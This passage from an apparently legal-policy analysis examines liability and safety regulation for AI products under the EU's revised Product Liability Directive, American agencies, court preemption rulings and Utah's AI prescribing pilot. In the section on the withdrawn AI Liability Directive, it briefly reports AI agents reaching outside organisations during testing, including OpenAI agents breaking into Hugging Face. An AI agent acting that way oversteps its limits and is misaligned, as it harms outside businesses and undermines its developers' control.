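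This exemption may not protect every AI developer that releases a model for free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is arguably acting commercially. Januschewsky tentatively takes a similar view of a free tool on a business's website. The recitals describe open-source software as code that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, so a model with a restrictive licence might not qualify.

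### Who counts as the manufacturer

A company that develops software counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's software under its own name. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. The same applies to an online marketplace that gave buyers the impression it was the seller.

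Many AI products combine one company's model with another company's app. The model is then a component, and if a defect in it makes the app defective, the injured person can recover the whole award from either company. If the app maker has no money, the victim can therefore still recover in full from the model's developer, whereas in the American examples a user with no money could leave the victim without full compensation. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions.

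A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. This could include a firm that retrains a general-purpose chatbot to give medical advice. But the directive's definition of control includes changes that the original developer authorises. A developer that invites customers to retrain its model may therefore find it harder to avoid liability for the retrained version.

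Using AI at work does not make a business a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. But a hospital that builds its own diagnostic system and uses it on patients might count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use.

### Updates and learning

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence but withdraws it when the defect comes from software, an update or a digital service within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. If an update makes a previously sound car brake too late, the owner can therefore claim under strict liability. Such a claim would be difficult in Florida.

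The rule on missing updates is less clear. A manufacturer can't use the defence when the defect results from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". But a recital says that the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, and the release of an improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. A carmaker that reserves better braking software for its new models is probably not liable unless the older cars have fallen below the level of safety the public may expect. Liability is much clearer for an unpatched security hole, the main example in the recitals. If the owner ignored an update the company offered, the company may owe less or nothing.

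Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This helps the owner of a system that was safe when sold but became dangerous through use, because the developer can't easily argue that the defect arose after the sale.

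The wording of these clauses is technology-neutral. They apply to the software in a conventional thermostat as much as to a driving system, and would apply to any other product that its manufacturer could alter remotely. In practice they will mostly help people with claims against software companies. This reflects a real difference between the products, since few other manufacturers keep control of what they have sold.

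### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant has produced enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. It can also require the company to present technical evidence, such as very long test logs, in a form that people can understand.

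If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, such as a glass bottle exploding. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

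The presumption that matters most for AI applies when the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. They then have to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The company can rebut this presumption, like all the others.

The article on this presumption refers to complexity rather than AI. According to the recitals, complex cases include those involving machine learning, innovative medical devices, and suspected links between a drug and an illness. The presumption therefore gives a patient who can't trace how a drug damaged her liver the same help as one who can't trace how software misread her scan. A person who falls from a broken ladder will rarely need it. Craig would presumably call this neutral, since it restores a balance that complexity had upset. Companies that make complex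 software will still lose some cases they would have won under the old rules.

Judges could apply the presumption in a way that singles out AI. The directive states in a recital that a claimant in an AI case need not explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. That is sensible, because claimants would otherwise have to explain systems that may be too opaque for anyone to understand. But if judges come to treat the label "AI" as enough, they could apply a presumption meant for opaque systems to a simple, well-documented program.

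The directive also doesn't define "likely". This matters in the earlier example, where 40 of 100 injuries were avoidable but nobody could tell which ones. If "likely" means more likely than not, all 100 victims still fail to prove causation. If it means something less, all 100 might succeed, and the developer would pay $20 million for $8 million of avoidable harm. The developer would struggle to rebut the presumption, since it can't identify the 40 either. The difference from ordinary law also depends on the country. The recitals note that national standards of proof often require a high degree of probability, but in Ireland a civil claimant already needs to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

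National versions of the directive already vary. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a tracker by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's bill lets courts order companies to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's limits such orders to how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for disobedience. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals also describe the "excessive difficulties" threshold in less demanding language. The directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether these versions are lawful.

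The Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026) that including software, imposing disclosure duties, easing the burden of proof and ending liability caps shift a balanced system against industry. These changes do favour claimants, as lawmakers intended. Whether the old system was balanced depends partly on how many valid claims failed for lack of evidence, which is hard to know because people seldom bring claims they can't prove.

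### Which losses count

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | An app misses a cancer |
| Property used at least partly for private purposes | Yes, except the defective product itself | Faulty charging software burns down a garage |
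| Property used only for work | No | A farm robot wrecks a greenhouse |
| Private data | Yes, if its loss costs something | An assistant deletes family photographs |
| Data used for work, even partly | No | The assistant deletes customer records |
| Money alone | No | An agent pays the wrong account |
| Loss of privacy, or discrimination | Not by itself | A hiring tool rejects older applicants |

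Suppose that in March 2027 a woman in Germany installs a newly released app that checks photographs of moles. The app's maker bought the image-recognition model from another company. In June, an update makes the app worse at recognising one kind of melanoma, and the app classifies hers as harmless. By the time a doctor finds the cancer, she needs treatment that costs her €30,000 in expenses and lost earnings.

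The app is a product, and her worsened illness is a personal injury. One missed cancer does not prove a defect, because no screening method catches every case. But when a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, the court must consider its failure to do so. She can ask for the test results from before and after the update. If they show the decline, the maker can't excuse itself by saying the app was sound in March. If the maker withholds them, the court presumes a defect. The court may also presume causation, since late treatment is a typical result of a missed melanoma. A notice telling users to see a doctor doesn't make a defective app safe, although she may recover less if she carelessly ignored obvious symptoms. If the model was defective, she can also claim the full €30,000 from its developer.

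A bank's AI agent for paying bills might send €30,000 of a customer's money to a stranger. The directive would give the customer no claim because the customer has lost only money, even though the agent is a product, like the software that examines moles, and its error is easier to prove than the missed cancer. If the shock caused a depression that a doctor certified, the directive could cover the illness and the earnings lost through it, but not the €30,000.

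The customer has to rely on the contract with the bank, payment law or national rules on fault. The contract may not help, since ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. The directive's ban on contractual limits does not change this, because it covers only claims created by the directive.

The usual argument for excluding purely financial losses is that they can spread almost without limit. A payment system that fails for an hour may cost thousands of businesses a sale, and their suppliers and employees may also lose money. Businesses can also agree in advance, by contract, how to divide such losses. These reasons are weaker for the bank's customer, who is one identifiable person with a fixed loss and probably had no chance to negotiate the terms. But the exclusion does not single out AI, since a customer who lost €30,000 to a mistake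 in an ordinary budgeting program would have no claim under the directive either. The difference between the patient and the bank customer comes from the domain, because the harm from medical software is usually physical injury, while the harm from financial software is usually lost money.

### Defects nobody could have found

The app maker may also have a development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the best knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, knowledge that emerges during that time counts too. If researchers publish a way to detect the melanoma error in 2028, the maker will probably lose the defence for patients whom the app misleads afterwards.

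The defence favours the makers of new products, as the American rule on unknowable dangers favoured Taser. It is also in tension with the recital on unexpected behaviour. A developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed the particular failure. The claimant could answer that learning systems were well known to fail sometimes in ways their developers had not seen, and that releasing one without adequate limits was the discoverable defect. As with foreseeability in negligence, the result depends on how specifically the court describes the problem.

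States may keep existing exceptions to the defence if they notify the European Commission, or add new ones for specific product categories if a public interest justifies them. Finland has long excluded the defence and plans to continue. Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines, Reed Smith reports. Freeman and colleagues list nine states that have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. If the melanoma error really was undiscoverable, the German patient would lose and a Finnish patient with the same app would win, though neither country's rule mentions AI.

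### When the new rules apply

National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own laws. It covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left out products released on the day of the deadline, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date.

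At least four of the 27 member states have adopted their laws in time. Hungary's parliament acted in December 2025, followed by Lithuania's in June 2026, and Croatia completed its law in July, according to Reed Smith. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), proposed the first full reform of the country's product liability law since 1989. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament passed the bill on 8 October, as scheduled (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October.

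Many other member states are late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Slovakia and the Netherlands were heading towards adopting their laws in the autumn, that seven states including France and Ireland had not published a draft, and that Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, but the government had not introduced a bill as of 4 December.

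Because a directive binds governments rather than companies, an injured person generally can't sue a manufacturer under it directly. In a country that misses the deadline, courts have to apply the old national law, but they must interpret it in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. They may be able to read a vague definition of a product as including software. They are less likely to be able to apply a presumption or order disclosure if the old law gives them no basis for doing so.

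The 1985 rules continue to apply to products supplied before 9 December 2026. They usually allow claims for ten years after a product first went on sale, so some victims will depend on them until 2036. Someone injured in 2030 by an app released in 2025 may still have to argue that software is a product.

A later change can bring an old product under the new rules. If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the modified system counts as new from then on. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. If a company launched a chatbot in 2023 and has kept revising it, the parties to a lawsuit may have to argue about which revision, if any, met this test. A company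 could benefit from having predicted a change, because a foreseen change might leave the product under the older, more lenient law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It would have applied only to fault-based claims involving AI, and would have made fault and causation easier to prove under each country's existing law.

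The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and presume carelessness if a company refused. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to prove the carelessness, show that it had probably influenced the output, and show that the output caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk class, this presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

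Suppose the bank customer proves that the bank skipped a required test of its payment agent. Under ordinary fault rules, she must also prove that the missing test led to this payment, which may be impossible if nobody can explain the agent's decision. The proposal could have supplied that link. It would have covered any damage that national fault law compensates, including financial losses in countries that allow such claims, and businesses could have used it too. But it would not have helped a customer who lost the same money through a clerk's mistake or a conventional program, however hard it was to prove the cause.

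The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during testing revived the dispute. In October 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, said that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). They included the Socialist Brando Benifei, the Green Kim van Sparrentak and the centre-right Axel Voss. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

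The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the withdrawal in a parliamentary debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal to be reinstated. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which people would call dangerous junk rather than an innovation, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and needs less regulation.

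The charger example is a weak argument for a new act, because the revised directive already treats the maker of a defective AI product much like the maker of a defective charger when someone is hurt. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The directive would not help a business in that position, because only individuals can claim compensation under it and a developer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service. Kokalari's rulebook leaves the same gap, since regulators can fine a company under the AI Act but victims have no right to damages under it. A European business could still sue under national fault rules, but it would have to prove what went wrong inside the developer's system without the presumptions that the Commission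 withdrew.

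## How product-safety regulators divide AI by sector

Safety regulators often act before anyone is hurt, so they sort products by intended use. The same image-recognition model could count as part of a medical device when an app uses it to detect melanoma, and as part of a vehicle when a car uses it to detect pedestrians. When a general chatbot uses it to answer a question about a mole, it may fall outside every American safety agency's responsibility. These categories determine what a company has to show before it sells a product and, in the United States, can also determine whether an injured person may sue.

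### Medical software

In American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent from evidence such as labels and advertising.

Makers of the riskiest devices, such as many implants, need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a route known as 510(k) clearance. Most AI devices have reached the market this way. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no suitable predecessor. The FDA used it in 2018 to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them.

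A 2016 statute excludes some software that helps health professionals make decisions from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and let the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

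None of these conditions mentions AI, and the FDA's examples depend on what the software does. A program can estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without being regulated as a device. If it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the prediction. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report can go unregulated, but one that reads the scan cannot. The software in the radiology experiments with mock jurors would therefore be a device, and so would a conventional program that did the same job.

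The condition about checking is harder for opaque systems to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and show how its logic applied to each patient. That is easy for a program that follows a published guideline but may be impossible for a large neural network. The condition will probably bring more AI systems than conventional programs under regulation. But it reflects a real difference in how easily doctors can check the software, and the exemption relies on doctors to catch its mistakes. The FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when a decision is urgent.

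The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that, under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program could therefore recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.

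The National Law Review notes that the FDA did not seek public comment before these changes. At the same time, the agency eased its oversight of some wellness products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen. A day later, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The article calls the January changes a significant shift, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, because many existing policies remain. Covington is right about the law, since the FDA still regards software that issues a specific directive as a device and could resume enforcing the rules without a new statute. The change may still be significant for a start-up that no longer has to apply for clearance.

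Software also changes more often than a pacemaker does. A maker that significantly changes a cleared or approved device normally needs a new FDA review. In 2022 Congress let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. For example, a company could plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners and release the result without another review, provided accuracy stayed above a stated level. Adapting the software to detect a different disease would need a new review. The statute covers devices of every kind, but the FDA wrote its main guidance on these plans for AI. The plans partly address Sharkey's concern that a single inspection at sale does not suit a system that keeps changing.

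### Road vehicles

No American agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test it afterwards. The standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but do not include a test of how well software drives.

A company may need federal permission to sell a driverless car because the car lacks a standard part, even though nobody has examined how well its software drives. If the company fits its software to a car with a conventional steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, it needs no federal permission to sell the car, although a state may require a permit to run it without a driver. If it removes the mirrors because no human needs them, it may have to ask for an exemption. In 2020 NHTSA exempted a small Nuro delivery vehicle that carried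 no people from rules on mirrors and windscreens.

NHTSA has more influence after a car is on the road, because it can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency said in 2016 that this power covers software. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed at an angle. Waymo updated the software in 444 cars and filed the change as a recall.

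Tesla recalled about two million cars that same month because Autopilot might not do enough to keep drivers attentive, which was also one of the complaints in *Benavides*. Tesla sent the remedy to the cars remotely. NHTSA applies the same legal test to Autopilot as to a faulty steering bolt.

The agency does single out automation when it collects information. In 2021 it began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Manufacturers do not have to report each crash of an ordinary car, so automated cars could look more dangerous than they are if people compare raw numbers of reports. But the reporting rule also lets the agency find a fault in every copy of the software before it causes many crashes.

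### Consumer goods and general chatbots

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates most other products that people use at home. Its statute covers any "article", or component of one, made for consumers, with exceptions for products such as cars, medicines and medical devices. The commission can therefore regulate software inside a physical product. If a robotic lawnmower runs over a child's foot because its vision software failed, the commission can pursue a recall as it could for a mower with a loose blade guard. Its power over an app that a consumer downloads separately is doubtful, because an app is hard to describe as an article.

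The commission's authority over AI can be uncertain even for a physical product, such as a talking teddy bear. The commission could clearly act if the bear's battery caught fire. But if the bear's chatbot told a four-year-old how to light a match, the commission would have to decide whether harmful words can be a product defect that creates a risk of injury. It has little experience with that question because older talking toys repeated a few phrases that somebody had checked.

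No American safety agency reviews general chatbots on websites before release or has clear authority to recall them. Such a chatbot is neither a vehicle nor an obvious "article", and it is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA states that software making treatment recommendations to patients, rather than to professionals, remains a device. An app sold to help people reduce their epilepsy medication would fit that description. ChatGPT allegedly gave one woman a schedule for doing that, but OpenAI sells it for general use.

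Regulating products by their intended use gives companies a reason to avoid stating a medical purpose. If two chatbots gave the same advice about a dose, the one advertised as a health adviser would face much heavier regulation. Intended use also matters for products without AI, since the FDA regulates a dosage calculator but not an encyclopaedia with a table of doses. But the test works less well for a product that can do the work of many specialised ones when its maker promotes it for none of those uses. Negligence law depends less on the maker's stated purpose, because a court can ask which uses were foreseeable.

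### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The 1976 federal law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury's finding that a design was defective can count as such a requirement, so the outcome of an injured patient's case may depend on the regulatory route the device took to market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. She blamed a defective wire, which Medtronic had sold through the FDA's 510(k) route. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed. The FDA had considered whether the device was equivalent to an older one, and had not required a particular design that a jury could contradict. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

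*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it above the pressure limit on its label. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, and the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this approval blocked his claims over its design and labelling. Justice Scalia reasoned that jurors see the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not believe Congress had meant to take away so many claims. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by departing from the approved design.

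Suppose two companies sell software containing the same model, which misses the same tumour in two patients. One company obtained premarket approval and the other used 510(k). The first patient will probably lose a claim that the design was defective, while the second can take that claim to a jury. If a third company's software fell outside the definition of a device, the FDA would have imposed no design requirements on it, so patients could sue that company too. The agency left more software unregulated in January, which may have exposed more developers to lawsuits.

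Because most AI devices use the 510(k) route, *Riegel* has so far protected few of their makers. The Supreme Court has not decided how De Novo authorisation affects claims. It is also unsettled whether premarket approval of a device and a plan for updating it covers later updates. The maker of a harmful update would presumably argue that it does. A patient who could show that the company had skipped a test in the plan would have a much better claim, because the company would have broken a federal requirement.

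The car-safety statute contains no such bar on design claims, and it provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still blocked a claim in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord while wearing a seat belt, and argued that the car should have had a driver's airbag. Federal regulators, who were phasing in the technology, had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Court held, five to four, that a duty to install airbags would have obstructed this policy.

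The Court took a narrower view in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), in which a passenger died wearing a lap belt without a shoulder strap. Regulators had also given manufacturers a choice in that case, but preserving the choice was not an important aim of the standard, so the family could sue.

A drug's route to market also affects whether patients can sue its maker. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient could sue the maker of a brand-name drug over an inadequate warning because the company could have strengthened the label itself. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients who had taken generic drugs could not sue the makers over inadequate warnings because federal law required generic makers to copy the brand-name label.

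| Case | Product | Federal rule that mattered | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | Pacemaker wire | 510(k) clearance | Yes |
| *Riegel* | Balloon catheter | Premarket approval | No |
| *Geier* | Car without a driver's airbag | A choice of restraints that regulators wanted to preserve | No |
| *Williamson* | Rear lap belt | A choice that was not an important federal aim | Yes |
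| *Levine* | Brand-name drug | Maker could strengthen the warning | Yes |
| *Mensing* | Generic drug | Maker had to copy the warning | No |

None of these products contained AI, so preemption is not specific to AI, even when it leads to different results for two victims of the same software error.

Driving software has little of this kind of protection because NHTSA has not set a standard for how it must drive. But if the agency adopted a rule that deliberately let manufacturers choose between cameras and laser sensors, so that both technologies could develop, a manufacturer could cite *Geier* against a claim that its car needed a laser sensor.

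Congress could also block injury claims directly. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that even the SELF DRIVE Act, which died in the Senate in 2018, would have overridden state rules on vehicle design but still allowed injury claims. Johnson opposes replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund because claims seemed unlikely to overwhelm the industry and a fund might weaken the incentive to make cars safer. One large verdict against Tesla and a series of settlements do not refute that forecast, although driverless taxis were much rarer when Johnson made it.

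Where federal law does not block a claim, a product's regulatory record is still useful evidence. Under the 1998 Restatement, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Complying with the regulation helps the maker but does not guarantee a win.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can also relax a general rule for AI alone. In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with the power to temporarily suspend or adjust a state rule for one company's AI product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Lawyers call this a regulatory sandbox.

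In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can prescribe only topical treatments to adults, and does not treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

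Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If that rate continued, and each patient in the second stage received one prescription, a physician would disagree with fewer than 20 of the 500 prescriptions after the system had already issued them. A disputed prescription for acne cream is unlikely to cause serious injury, which is presumably why the state started there.

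The permission is technology-specific because the programme is open only to AI. A nurse or pharmacist with the same record of agreement could not apply. But Nolla also has obligations that an ordinary clinic does not. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the pilots must file monthly reports and either insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI. Such cover may be hard to find if more insurers exclude AI.

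Unlike premarket approval, Utah's permission does not protect the company from lawsuits. Patients keep their malpractice claims, and the company cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms. A licensed physician is always the official prescriber, but in the second stage that physician will not have seen the patient's case before the prescription goes out. A patient harmed by a bad prescription might have to sue the company or argue that the physician supervised the system carelessly.

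A state also cannot waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Under the FDA's guidance, the system is probably a device because it analyses photographs of patients' faces for a medical purpose and gives its results to patients. Either feature would take it outside the exemption for decision-support software. The FDA can still choose not to enforce its rules against products it considers low-risk. The state says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority.

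In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic was using AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal.

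The state later tightened Doctronic's terms. At first, the company could ask to move beyond full review after 250 prescriptions of any kind. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has removed two drugs from its list. One advantage of a temporary permission is that the state can change the safeguards without waiting for an injured patient to sue.

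### How the European rules fit together

European product-safety law also sorts products by use, but the AI Act adds requirements for some products because they contain AI. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe where no more specific EU rule covers the risk. It does not single out any technology, but it requires companies to consider a product's ability to learn and change. Its definition of a product as an "item" does not mention software, so it less clearly applies to a standalone chatbot than to a talking toy bear.

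In Europe, separate laws cover machinery, toys, medical devices and other sectors. Manufacturers can assess some products themselves, but riskier ones need an assessment by an independent organisation. Cars need approval from a national authority before sale, which the United States does not require.

The AI Act builds on this division. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain sector laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Makers of high-risk systems must meet additional requirements, including on training data, accuracy and human oversight. The maker of a surgical robot with AI therefore has obligations that the maker of an equally dangerous robot without AI does not.

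The General Product Safety Regulation is not on the list of sector laws, so an AI-controlled lamp subject only to that regulation does not become high-risk in this way. The laws for cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the list, Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these products, and lawmakers instead have to write its requirements into the rules for those sectors.

Cybersecurity law treats AI more like other technologies. Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products with or without AI, took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

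### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament had backed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

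The EU's high-risk rules for AI inside products will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives toys and medical devices as examples. The rules for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A maker could launch a device in July 2028 and sell the same model for years. The delay also means that people seeking compensation under the revised product liability directive cannot yet rely on a breach of these requirements to have the court presume a defect.

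The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. In a lift, an AI system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but one that predicts where people will call the lift is not, because it only saves them time. This exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger someone. A system sold as a convenience would still be a safety component if its failure could make the lift move with the doors open.

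Factory robots and other machinery moved to Section B, alongside cars. By August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. If it does, workers should be about as safe as before, and manufacturers will have one set of rules to follow.

Medical devices did not get the same treatment. MedTech Europe, which represents the device industry, reports that Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into sector law, but the Council, where national governments negotiate, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. The industry is now seeking that change through a separate revision of the device laws. Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further measure imposing them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in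 vitro medical device regulation*.

RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee largely kept that proposal. The Council of the EU had expected Parliament to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the vote will be in December. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text. Until they do, makers of AI devices have to prepare for obligations in 2028 that may never apply to them directly.

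Product-safety regulation leaves less of a gap for general chatbots in Europe than in the United States. The omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. This would usually include a chatbot that a company runs on its own model. The office has the powers of a product-safety authority, including the power to order recalls. But it can use them only to enforce the AI Act, and general-use chatbots do not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

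One new prohibition applies to general-purpose systems. From December 2026, companies may not supply AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools designed for this purpose, and it also covers a general image generator if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. This test resembles the one courts use for negligence, but a regulator can apply it before any victim comes forward.

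## Consumer-protection law applied to AI companies

Consumer-protection agencies can also act before a victim comes forward, and they do not have to classify the product first. They ask whether a business misled its customers or treated them unfairly, whatever it was selling, so consumer-protection rules may be the easiest of the general rules to apply neutrally to AI. The *Complaint* against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) notes that Florida's statute covers trade in any good, service or other "thing of value". A judge could apply that statute without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a question that took up much of the Character.AI case.

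Other obstacles to a tort claim also matter less. Consumer-protection law covers purely financial losses. An official who doubts an advertisement can check it by testing the system from outside, even if nobody can explain how the system works. Section 230 does not protect a company's own advertising, and neither does the First Amendment if the advertising is misleading.

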